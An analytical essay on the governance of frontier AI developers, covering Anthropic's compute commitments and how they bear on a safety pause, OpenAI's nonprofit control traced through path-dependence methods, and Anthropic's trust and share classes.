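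Infobae puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $132bn at the end of September 2026. Its commitments average $5.9bn a month in the first year and $9.8bn a month after that until the end of 2030. A rough version of the pause calculation is that Anthropic could pay these commitments for about 18 months with no revenue, not counting wages and other costs. It also planned to sell shares in November, to the public and to business partners. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that this would raise $84.6bn after fees at the middle of the price range. That would cover almost nine more months of commitments.

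So Anthropic is much further from insolvency than the hypothetical developer, and could probably afford a complete pause of several months. A pause in training alone might even raise its revenue at first. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, when customers wanted more than the company could supply. Anthropic could have sold them some of that capacity, at least where the chips were suitable.

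Anthropic would find years of slow growth harder to survive. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0bn, an annual rate of about $68bn, slightly less than the compute payments due over the following year. Compute payments then average about $117bn a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To cover them, Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by more than 70%, cancel contracts, borrow or sell more shares.

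EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its expectations so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. If he is right, a voluntary slowdown would endanger the company only if revenue fell below that cautious forecast. But revenue can fall quickly, because many customers can cut their spending at any time and five of them supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

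### OpenAI and the cloud companies

Less is public about OpenAI's obligations. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, OpenAI's 2025 accounts became known through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07bn and costs of $34bn. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is more than OpenAI earned from all its customers. These figures show how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft in 2025, but not how much it must pay in future.

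The best-known figure for OpenAI's future spending is the $500bn for Stargate, an infrastructure plan. OpenAI expects to share the costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Because the $500bn is for a shared plan, not a contract, it cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's $900.9bn.

The largest technology companies face less danger from fixed costs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* points out that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to build data centres themselves, while younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI rely on others. Even so, Yeni Şafak reports that Google and Meta are seeking new funding for their expansion. If Google DeepMind stopped selling models for a year, Google could still pay its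 bills from advertising, but Anthropic has no other business to fall back on. The solvency problem is therefore worst for the independent developers, one of which has promised to put safety ahead of profit when necessary.

### Do suppliers gain a hold over safety decisions?

Anthropic's suppliers are often its investors and lenders too. Amazon and Google agreed to invest $6bn between them in 2023, and Anthropic then spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may cover some of its Broadcom rent by issuing up to $42bn of debt notes that can convert into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. The notes may then also convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full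 $42bn, the extra interest would be about $1.7bn a year, and the notes would convert into shares worth more than $49bn.

If Anthropic held back a dangerous model and missed the revenue conditions as a result, its borrowing would become more expensive even if everyone at Broadcom agreed with the decision. Other funding has similar conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30bn of funding to revenue targets. According to Mint, Amazon will release up to $15bn of financing in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. This would make it costly to stop expanding. Directors deciding whether to delay a model would know about these conditions.

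Suppliers could also apply pressure deliberately. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build rival models, yet Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud services. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A supplier can influence a developer even without a vote, as Microsoft did when it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff during the 2023 crisis.

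The SpaceXAI agreements are the easiest of Anthropic's contracts for it to leave, but they may also give the supplier the most power. From early 2027, either side can end them with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and competes with Anthropic, could then withdraw compute worth about $3.1bn a month. The Broadcom leases are much harder for Anthropic to leave, but Broadcom cannot leave them either.

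None of this gives the suppliers recognised authority to decide what Anthropic trains or releases. Amazon's stake, for instance, is capped at 12% and carries no votes or board seat. Suppliers would not always oppose a pause, either. As long as Anthropic stays solvent, Google and Amazon receive their minimum payments even if it uses no compute, and a pause might help their own models catch up. The reports on the filing describe clauses that could discourage caution, but no case in which a supplier used one to influence a release.

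### The bargaining power of a large debtor

A company that owes this much also has power over its creditors. If Anthropic ran short of cash and asked for easier terms, its suppliers might lose more by refusing than by agreeing.

Broadcom would have good reason to accept late or lower payments from Anthropic, because it would have to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63bn of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. According to UA.News, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must make up the difference between the price at which the equipment sells and 72.5% of the amount outstanding. If $50bn were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20bn, Broadcom would pay $16.25bn (72.5% of $50bn is $36.25bn) and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75bn.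 Broadcom's liability could reach about $43bn. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA adds that Google's TPU chips are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

Market conditions probably matter even more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0bn on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). While short-term prices stay this high, a supplier could gain by releasing Anthropic from a contract and renting the same chips to another customer. The contracts would then do little to prevent a single company from pausing.

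If the whole industry paused, the suppliers' other big customers would pause at the same time. Suppliers would then have few people to rent the chips to, and much more reason to insist on payment than if one developer paused alone. This creates a problem for Amodei, who called in September 2026 for slower progress across the industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Slowing down together would protect each developer from losing customers to rivals, but it would also make unused compute harder to get rid of.

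Anthropic's contracts change often. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic and SpaceXAI amended some of their agreements during 2026. The maximum Anthropic might pay SpaceXAI rose from $84.5bn in the September draft that CNA describes to $120.5bn in the public filing of October, and its minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4bn to $44.9bn. These changes all increased what Anthropic might owe, so they are poor evidence that suppliers would accept less from a customer in trouble.

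Anthropic has also tried to depend less on any one supplier. It built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (UA.News, *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, 2026). This lowers its switching costs, which should help it negotiate new contracts, but it does not reduce the minimum payments in the contracts it has already signed.

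### Whose control do the commitments entrench?

A compute contract binds a company regardless of who runs it. If Anthropic replaced its whole board, the company would still owe Google and Amazon the same amounts. The contracts therefore entrench a plan for rapid growth more than they entrench the people who chose it.

Long-term compute commitments may indirectly help the people who control Anthropic keep that control. Newcomers and public laboratories can't use the scarce compute that Anthropic has reserved. The founders have also raised money from suppliers without giving them votes, so insiders keep control as long as the company can pay. If it couldn't, creditors might demand a say in how it operates or in who buys it. Suppliers would be most likely to gain real control if the company defaulted, which they would much rather avoid.

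According to Yeni Şafak's summary, the International Monetary Fund worries that if AI turns out to be less profitable than expected, share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and suppliers would lose revenue they had counted on. A government that ordered a long pause could cause the same losses. As more lenders and pension funds come to depend on these payments, ministers may become more reluctant to order one. This feedback would favour private developers as a class, though nobody has yet tested it by seriously attempting a pause.

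Data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity, and a company cannot easily move one abroad. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports. Some of Anthropic's commitments take effect only if regulators approve. A government can fairly easily refuse to connect a data centre before it is built, but closing one that is already open would mean confronting its owners, lenders and workers.

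## Founding choices and how path dependence is tested: the case of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit still appoints the whole board of the company that grew out of it. OpenAI's executives tried to end that arrangement in 2024 and failed. OpenAI is therefore the best case for testing whether a founding choice can entrench control of an AI developer. The choice helps explain why nonprofit control survived, mainly because it put the company under charity law. It explains much less about who runs OpenAI, a question that staff and investors settled in five days in November 2023.

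### Recognising a critical juncture

Turning points in a company's history are easy to find in hindsight. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) criticize political scientists for using the term "critical juncture" casually, and define it more strictly as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The period must be short compared with the duration of its effects, so a decade may count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year.

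The historian also has to name the outcome, since the same month can be critical for one institution and unimportant for another. A period can be critical even if nothing changed, provided that people with the power to change the institution seriously considered doing so and decided against it. Historians who leave out these near misses study only the cases in which something changed, so they can't tell why change happened in those cases and not in others.

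Two events in the history of the European Union show how the definition works. At the suggestion of a low-level German customs official, negotiators of the Treaty of Rome let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. They could easily have left this out, and no government foresaw how far it would strengthen the court. More referrals gave the court more case law, which supported bolder rulings. Capoccia and Kelemen count this as a critical juncture. They doubt that the court's rulings of 1963 and 1964 were one, although those rulings let individuals rely on European law and gave it priority over national law. The court wanted that power and had plenty of cases, so it might well have ruled the same way a few years later if it had not done so then.

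To find out whether a choice was open, they recommend reconstructing the options people had at the time, including rejected ones. The imagined alternative should change as little of the real history as possible. Asking what would have happened if OpenAI's founders had picked another structure they discussed is much more useful than asking what would have happened if Google had never existed.

Capoccia and Kelemen also offer a formula for how critical a juncture was:

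criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. For example, suppose the outcome is nonprofit control of OpenAI in October 2025. Suppose also that six months of discussion in 2015 raised its probability from 10% to 50%, and that a four-month dispute in 2025 raised it from 30% to 90%. The 2015 discussion ended 118 months before the outcome and scores about 0.70. The dispute ended six months before the outcome and scores about 0.22, even though it raised the probability more.

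These probabilities are invented, and Capoccia and Kelemen don't want anyone to calculate real scores. The formula is useful because it makes people who disagree about history state their assumptions. It also favours early causes by design, which matters when someone calls a founding choice the most important event in a company's history.

### Reinforcement and reaction

Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, distinguishes two kinds of sequence that can follow a contingent event. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an institution forms and then keeps reproducing itself, as Stephenson's gauge did. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), a discussion of Mahoney's article, gives the example of American interstate highways. Because the US government favoured roads in the 1950s, it is now difficult to run passenger railways there without losing money.

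In a reactive sequence, each event provokes the next. A strike might lead to a lockout, the lockout to riots and the riots to a new labour law that neither side wanted. Mahoney counts both reactive and self-reinforcing sequences as path dependence if earlier conditions cannot explain the first event and later events follow from it fairly predictably. Only self-reinforcing sequences fit the narrower definition that economists such as Arthur use. People tend to grow more attached to an arrangement that reinforces itself, whereas one that survives a chain of reactions may have made opponents at each step.

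### Hoops and smoking guns

Process tracing is the systematic examination of evidence about how events unfolded within a single case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, explains it with a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. He distinguishes four tests by what passing or failing each one implies for an explanation. The examples in the table come from an imagined murder.

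| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The suspect owed money |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | The suspect was in town that night |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely | A witness found the suspect holding the gun |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals ruled out | Ruled out | A clear recording of the killer's face |

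Real evidence is rarely this clear-cut, so putting numbers on the tests helps. Suppose an explanation starts with a 50% chance of being right. In a hoop test, the evidence might be 95% likely if the explanation is right and 60% likely if it is wrong. Finding the evidence raises the chance only to 61%, but failing to find it cuts the chance to 11%. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence might be 20% likely if the explanation is right and 1% likely if it is wrong. Finding it raises the chance to 95%, while failing to find it lowers the chance only to 45%.

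In *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, Vergne and Durand (2010) doubt that historical case studies can establish path dependence. They argue that researchers confuse a process, in which history reinforces itself, with an outcome, lock-in, and so may assume that an institution that has lasted must have reinforced itself. They prefer simulations, experiments and counterfactual investigation. OpenAI's history has happened only once, so researchers cannot rerun it from the same start and count how often each outcome occurs, as they can with Arthur's model of competing technologies.

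*Path Dependence or Path Creation?* (2010), a reply to Vergne and Durand, disputes their assumptions. On this view, people manipulate self-reinforcing mechanisms for their own ends, and lock-in is only a pause in a path they are still making. The disagreement matters for studying OpenAI because Altman was involved at every step and had his own aims. Still, Vergne and Durand accept counterfactual investigation, which Capoccia and Kelemen also recommend, and OpenAI's history offers unusually good material for it.

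### The nonprofit of 2015

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its legal purpose was to ensure that humanity benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

OpenAI's founders could have started an ordinary company. DeepMind's founders had done so in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In November 2015 Musk wrote to Altman that a standard company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better than the structure they were planning. OpenAI published the email nine years later, during its legal dispute with him. The founders had therefore raised an alternative among themselves weeks before the launch, which is close to the ideal counterfactual for testing path dependence. Nobody outside the founding group blocked it, as there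 were no investors yet and hardly any staff.

The email is good evidence that an alternative existed, but weaker evidence that the choice was contingent. If the founders needed a nonprofit to recruit researchers who distrusted Google, most people in their position might have chosen one too.

OpenAI's founders nearly abandoned its purely nonprofit structure in 2017, when they realised how much money frontier research would need and discussed creating a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted majority ownership and the post of chief executive, and the others refused. He left the board in February 2018. If that account is right, a dispute among the founders blocked the change without any intervention by a regulator or investor.

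### The capped-profit arm of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under its nonprofit. Investors and staff could own stakes in it, but their returns were capped. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10m could receive at most $1bn, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) lists two other features that set OpenAI apart from a conventional start-up: the nonprofit had undisputed control of the business, and managers had a legal duty to put safety ahead of profit. Microsoft invested $1bn in July 2019.

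OpenAI changed its structure because it needed money, but that doesn't explain why the new structure was unusual. A typical start-up would have sold ordinary shares. OpenAI's directors could not just give the laboratory to investors, because a charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose. They could have sold it for a fair price or kept it small enough to run on donations. The staff could have left to start again elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders later did.

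The 2015 choice to found OpenAI as a nonprofit passes a hoop test, since the nonprofit had to exist before OpenAI could need a structure built around it. It does not pass a smoking-gun test, because Anthropic's founders also chose an unusual structure and had no existing nonprofit to work around.

The new arm also brought in people whose wealth depended on the company's value but who had no say in choosing its directors, which mattered a great deal four years later.

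### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, safety was apparently part of the reason. They report that 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

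The 2015 choice explains how four directors could dismiss the head of such a valuable company without asking any investor, but not why they failed. They had every legal right to keep Altman out, so if legal authority settled who controls a developer, the dismissal would have stood. It didn't, so that explanation fails a hoop test. Control depends on other people recognising it, and within three days almost the entire staff had refused to recognise the board's.

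Staff loyalty is harder to separate from investor pressure. Employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had jobs waiting for them. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86bn, and OpenAI's collapse would have ruined that deal. Employees who admired Altman would have signed the letter, but so would those worried about money, so the signatures are only straw-in-the-wind evidence of motive. Private messages from that weekend would be better evidence.

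The directors did have alternatives. Reuters reported that they approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. They could also have stood firm, but this looked pointless because staff were threatening to leave, and the directors would have kept control of a company with few people left in it.

Those five days were a critical juncture for the membership of OpenAI's board but hardly for nonprofit control of the company, because the new directors joined the same nonprofit board and had the same legal powers.

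### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must by law balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares and pay for charitable work but give up control. Investors wanted OpenAI to restructure, and the $40bn funding deal of March 2025 allowed SoftBank to cut the sum to as little as $20bn if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

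Opponents used charity law to resist the plan. OpenAI was a Delaware charity based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a duty to protect its assets. In April 2025 a group of legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), asking them to stop the plan. The group argued that OpenAI's mission had always been to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, so a change that helped the company build AGI faster could still harm the charity. Former employees also filed a brief urging a federal court in California to take the limits of the original nonprofit form seriously, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

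OpenAI gave up the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. In a letter to employees, Altman described what remained of the plan as a move to a normal structure "where everyone has stock", without the old limits on returns.

The company's explanation is close to smoking-gun evidence that charity law led to its decision. A company that wanted to please investors had little reason to credit officials with a decision it would have made anyway. But it still needed those officials' approval, so it had some reason to flatter them. Board minutes showing that the directors would have decided differently without the officials' involvement would be more convincing.

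SoftBank completed its investment by the end of 2025 even though the nonprofit had kept control. Investors apparently cared more about getting ordinary shares than about who appointed the directors. If so, investor pressure to end nonprofit control was weaker than it had looked, and the attorneys general had less opposition to overcome.

### The settlement of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that changed how its ownership was divided. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. Despite its minority stake, the foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them.

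The two attorneys general let the deal go through on conditions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to add safeguards and can halt the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

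It is unclear how much these powers would be worth in a crisis. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told the journalist Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he thinks the directors are no more constrained than those of 2023 were. Future directors could therefore again do something that investors hate, though he considers this unlikely soon. Gioino notes that Altman selected the current board, although Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, was still a director when the deal closed. Gioino also notes that nearly every foundation director sits on the company's board. This overlap is a weakness because the directors mostly supervise themselves.

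A committee that halted a profitable model would also face the kind of opposition that defeated the board in 2023, with far more money at stake. The power to halt releases is probably most useful when the staff agree that a model is dangerous and the committee only has to overrule a few executives.

OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, which drew criticism. Fried thinks the change matters little, because the foundation must still attend to safety under its agreements with the attorneys general. That seems right as a matter of law, since directors can reinterpret a mission statement much more easily than a condition that two state officials can enforce.

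### Comparing the explanations

Each explanation can be put through a hoop test by asking what it would have predicted for October 2025.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 choice, working through charity law | The charity keeps control or receives a fair price for it | It kept control and received a large stake |
| Investor pressure | Investors get ordinary shares and the power to choose directors | They got only the shares |
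| Staff loyalty to Altman | The plan that Altman backed goes through | He withdrew the main part of it |

The 2015 founding choice best explains who controls OpenAI, while investor pressure better explains why OpenAI abolished the limits on returns. Staff loyalty decided the 2023 crisis but seems to have mattered little in 2025.

Charity law applied to OpenAI only because of the founders' choice in 2015, so the law and the choice are not rival explanations. Musk's own AI company, xAI, shows what can happen when charity law does not apply. He founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. It dropped that status in 2024, and the public learned of this only when CNBC reported it more than a year later. There was no charity for an attorney general to protect. If OpenAI's founders had taken Musk's advice in 2015, its executives could probably have rearranged the main company almost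 as easily.

But charity law allowed other outcomes. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in the 1990s, the state had it endow two foundations with about $3bn, and the foundations did not run the insurer. The attorneys general could have accepted a similar bargain for OpenAI. OpenAI needed their consent because it had been founded as a nonprofit in 2015, but they could choose what to ask for in return. Other officials, or the same officials without a public campaign, might have settled for money. The first months of 2025 were therefore also a critical juncture, even though the nonprofit kept control.

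OpenAI's nonprofit control meets two of the three conditions for strong path dependence. Its origin looks fairly contingent, and leaving the arrangement has proved very hard. There is little sign of the third condition, self-reinforcement, because the arrangement didn't become more attractive to the people who lived under it. Executives tried to end it, and Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, copied it when they left to start their own companies. That also suggests entrenchment in Levinson and Sachs's sense, since many of the people involved would not choose the arrangement again.

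Mahoney's reactive sequence fits OpenAI's history much better. The nonprofit couldn't raise enough money, so its directors created a for-profit arm. The arm gave investors and staff a large stake in the company, which they defended when the board dismissed Altman. Investors then wanted OpenAI to become a normal company. The plan to do this alarmed former employees and charity lawyers, and the attorneys general imposed a compromise.

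One barrier to leaving the arrangement did grow with time, because the nonprofit's control of OpenAI became more expensive to buy as the company became more valuable. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4bn for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board refused, but after that it would have struggled to persuade an attorney general that control was worth only a few billion. The higher price gave nobody inside the company a new reason to like the arrangement.

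Altman's position is a more plausible case of self-reinforcement. After he returned, several of the researchers most worried about safety left, and the people who replaced them chose to join a company he ran. Each departure would have made another revolt against him less likely. But this is hard to prove, because people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons.

### Did OpenAI ever choose its structure?

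Fried told Gioino that OpenAI never chose its arrangement "except for the initial nonprofit structure". He argued that once OpenAI needed money, nobody could design the for-profit arm from scratch, only do the best that the earlier choice allowed. He contrasted this with Anthropic, whose founders chose their structure when they could have picked any.

He is right that each later structure would be a strange one to design from scratch. His claim is also a good reason not to treat OpenAI's structure as a considered view about how to govern AI. But he goes too far if he means that the founding choice determined everything after it. OpenAI's leaders decided how high to set the limits on returns, whether to take Microsoft's money, and whether to seek an end to nonprofit control in 2024. The directors chose to dismiss Altman in 2023, though the structure did not force them to.

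The argument also depends on the assumption that OpenAI had to stay at the frontier. A nonprofit laboratory with a budget of a few hundred million dollars a year could have published research without selling stakes. OpenAI's leaders wanted to build the most capable models, and that ambition made the nonprofit form a constraint. The 2015 choice of a nonprofit form and the ambition together explain the later structures, and either one alone would have led to quite different ones.

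### Musk's lawsuit and the evidence it produced

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming that they had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland ruled against him. A win for Musk could have reopened the October 2025 settlement, so the verdict removed one threat to it. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI has kept to its mission because, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that day, the jury had considered whether Musk was wronged, not whether the public was. OpenAI's nonprofit charter gave the attorneys general their power over the restructuring, and they used it to keep the nonprofit in control. The commentary may still be right in claiming that the charter failed to save OpenAI's mission.

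The suit may matter more to historians for its documents than for its verdict. Much of the best evidence about OpenAI's early choices comes from emails that one side released to damage the other. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. In an October 2025 deposition, nearly two years after Altman's dismissal, Sutskever described a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that he had written for the other directors.

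This evidence is valuable, but its selection was far from neutral. OpenAI published Musk's November 2015 email because it made him look inconsistent. Lawyers had less reason to look for emails showing the founders calmly agreeing about the nonprofit, or staff explaining why they had signed the 2023 letter. The absence of a decisive document is therefore weak evidence, since nobody may have searched for one. SoftBank and Microsoft have released even less about their private negotiations, so the record probably understates investor pressure.

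Vergne and Durand's doubt is hard to answer with so few companies to compare. No other frontier developer began as a charity, so nobody can check how often that choice leads to the same outcome. More nonprofit insurers and hospitals have become companies, and a study of them could estimate how often regulators let a charity give up control in exchange for money. But their staff could not have shut them down by leaving together for another employer within days, as OpenAI's staff could have by moving to Microsoft. OpenAI's history can show that a founding choice gave outsiders a veto over a particular change and that legal authority is not enough to run a developer, but it cannot show how likely either result was.

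The period is also short, since OpenAI's present structure dates only from October 2025.

### A share sale as the next test

Selling shares to the public would give OpenAI's investors a new reason to object to the foundation's powers. When Gioino interviewed Fried in June 2026, observers expected OpenAI to attempt such a sale. Fried said that if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if it went back to the attorneys general for changes. Buyers might accept a foundation that appoints every director, as SoftBank did, or they might demand a discount large enough to make executives try again to change the structure.

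OpenAI would still need the consent of the attorneys general to change the conditions it agreed with them. Both offices are elected, so the officials who decide may not be the ones who set the conditions. If they refused despite a low valuation, that would be strong evidence that the 2015 choice still constrains the company through charity law. If they let the foundation give up its power over directors in return for more shares, OpenAI would have followed the insurers of the 1990s, and the founding choice would have only delayed the loss of nonprofit control.

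## Veto points in company charters

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no attorneys general guarding its mission. Its founders and their lawyers instead wrote barriers to change into its charter, which fixes the powers of its shareholders and directors. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, but public investors have no realistic way to take control of it against the founders' wishes. The founders and an independent trust can also block each other in a fight over the board, which helps whoever already runs the company.

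### How veto players block change

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of veto players in *Veto Players* (2002). Because a change needs the consent of every veto player, adding players or moving their aims further apart tends to leave fewer changes that all of them will accept.

Suppose three people must agree on how fast an AI developer releases its models, on a scale from 0 (very slow) to 10 (very fast). Their ideal speeds are 2, 5 and 8, and the current speed is 4. Each accepts a change only if it brings the speed closer to their own ideal.

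| Ideal speed | Distance from the current speed | Speeds this person would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Between 0 and 4 |
| 5 | 1 | Between 4 and 6 |
| 8 | 4 | Anything above 4 |

No new speed satisfies all three people, so nothing changes. If the person at 2 loses their veto, any speed between 4 and 6 can pass.

If three people prefer speeds of 2, 5 and 8, and each can veto a change from the current speed of 4, taking the veto away from the person at 5 would not make change easier. The person at 2 would still reject any higher speed, and the person at 8 would still reject any lower one. Tsebelis calls this absorption. As a result, a charter that requires the consent of six bodies may be no harder to change than one that requires the consent of two, if the other four hold views between those two.

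The starting point matters as well. If the company were releasing models at speed 9, all three people would agree to slow down to any speed between 7 and 9. Whoever makes the proposals also has an advantage. If the company started at speed 4 and only the people who prefer 5 and 8 had vetoes, the person who prefers 5 would propose 5, while the person who prefers 8 would propose a speed just under 6.

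### The trust's terms in 2023

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with places for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. It gave the trust a special class of shares, Class T, that let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years, and called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

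The trust's power is indirect. Trustees receive advance notice of certain major decisions but cannot veto them. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Directors can, so trustees who controlled a majority of the board could remove a chief executive by first electing directors who shared their view, whereas OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive directly in 2023.

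Three of the lawyers who designed the trust described how to change its terms. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, there were three ways:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could impose one without the trustees' consent.

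The trustees could therefore veto changes made by the first two routes but not the third, which the lawyers described as a failsafe for shareholders. The required supermajority would rise over time, as the company gained experience with the trust and the stakes grew, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The objection was fair, because the trust would be much weaker if 60% of shareholders could abolish it than if 95% were needed.

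The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. The trust's membership has almost entirely changed since 2023. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists four trustees as of October 2026, and only the health-charity executive Neil Buddy Shah was among the original five. The others are Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. The trustees who left include Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. thezvi concludes that the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Knowing the trust's formal powers isn't enough to predict how the trustees would use them, and trustees with little technical background might rely more on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

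### Five classes of shares

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new voting structure before its IPO. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the structure was modeled on founder control at Palantir, a data-analysis company. The table draws on descriptions of the prospectus by Financial Express and thezvi.

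| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven founders | Always 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |
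| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few special matters | No |

There is only one Class F share, and the number of votes it carries changes with the number of other votes. If the Class A shares carried 10bn votes, it would carry about 10.04bn. If Anthropic then issued 2bn more Class A shares, it would carry about 12.05bn. The company can therefore raise any amount of money by selling shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

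Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to use the Class F share, although some decisions need more votes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A vote, provided enough Class A holders took part. Public investors could therefore decide a question on which the founders were evenly split. Founders who leave lose their vote, so if only three remained, two could direct a majority of the company's general votes.

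### Who chooses the seventh director?

According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees freely choose three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trustees also nominate the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Most press accounts instead say that the trust elects a majority of the board, which would mean four directors.

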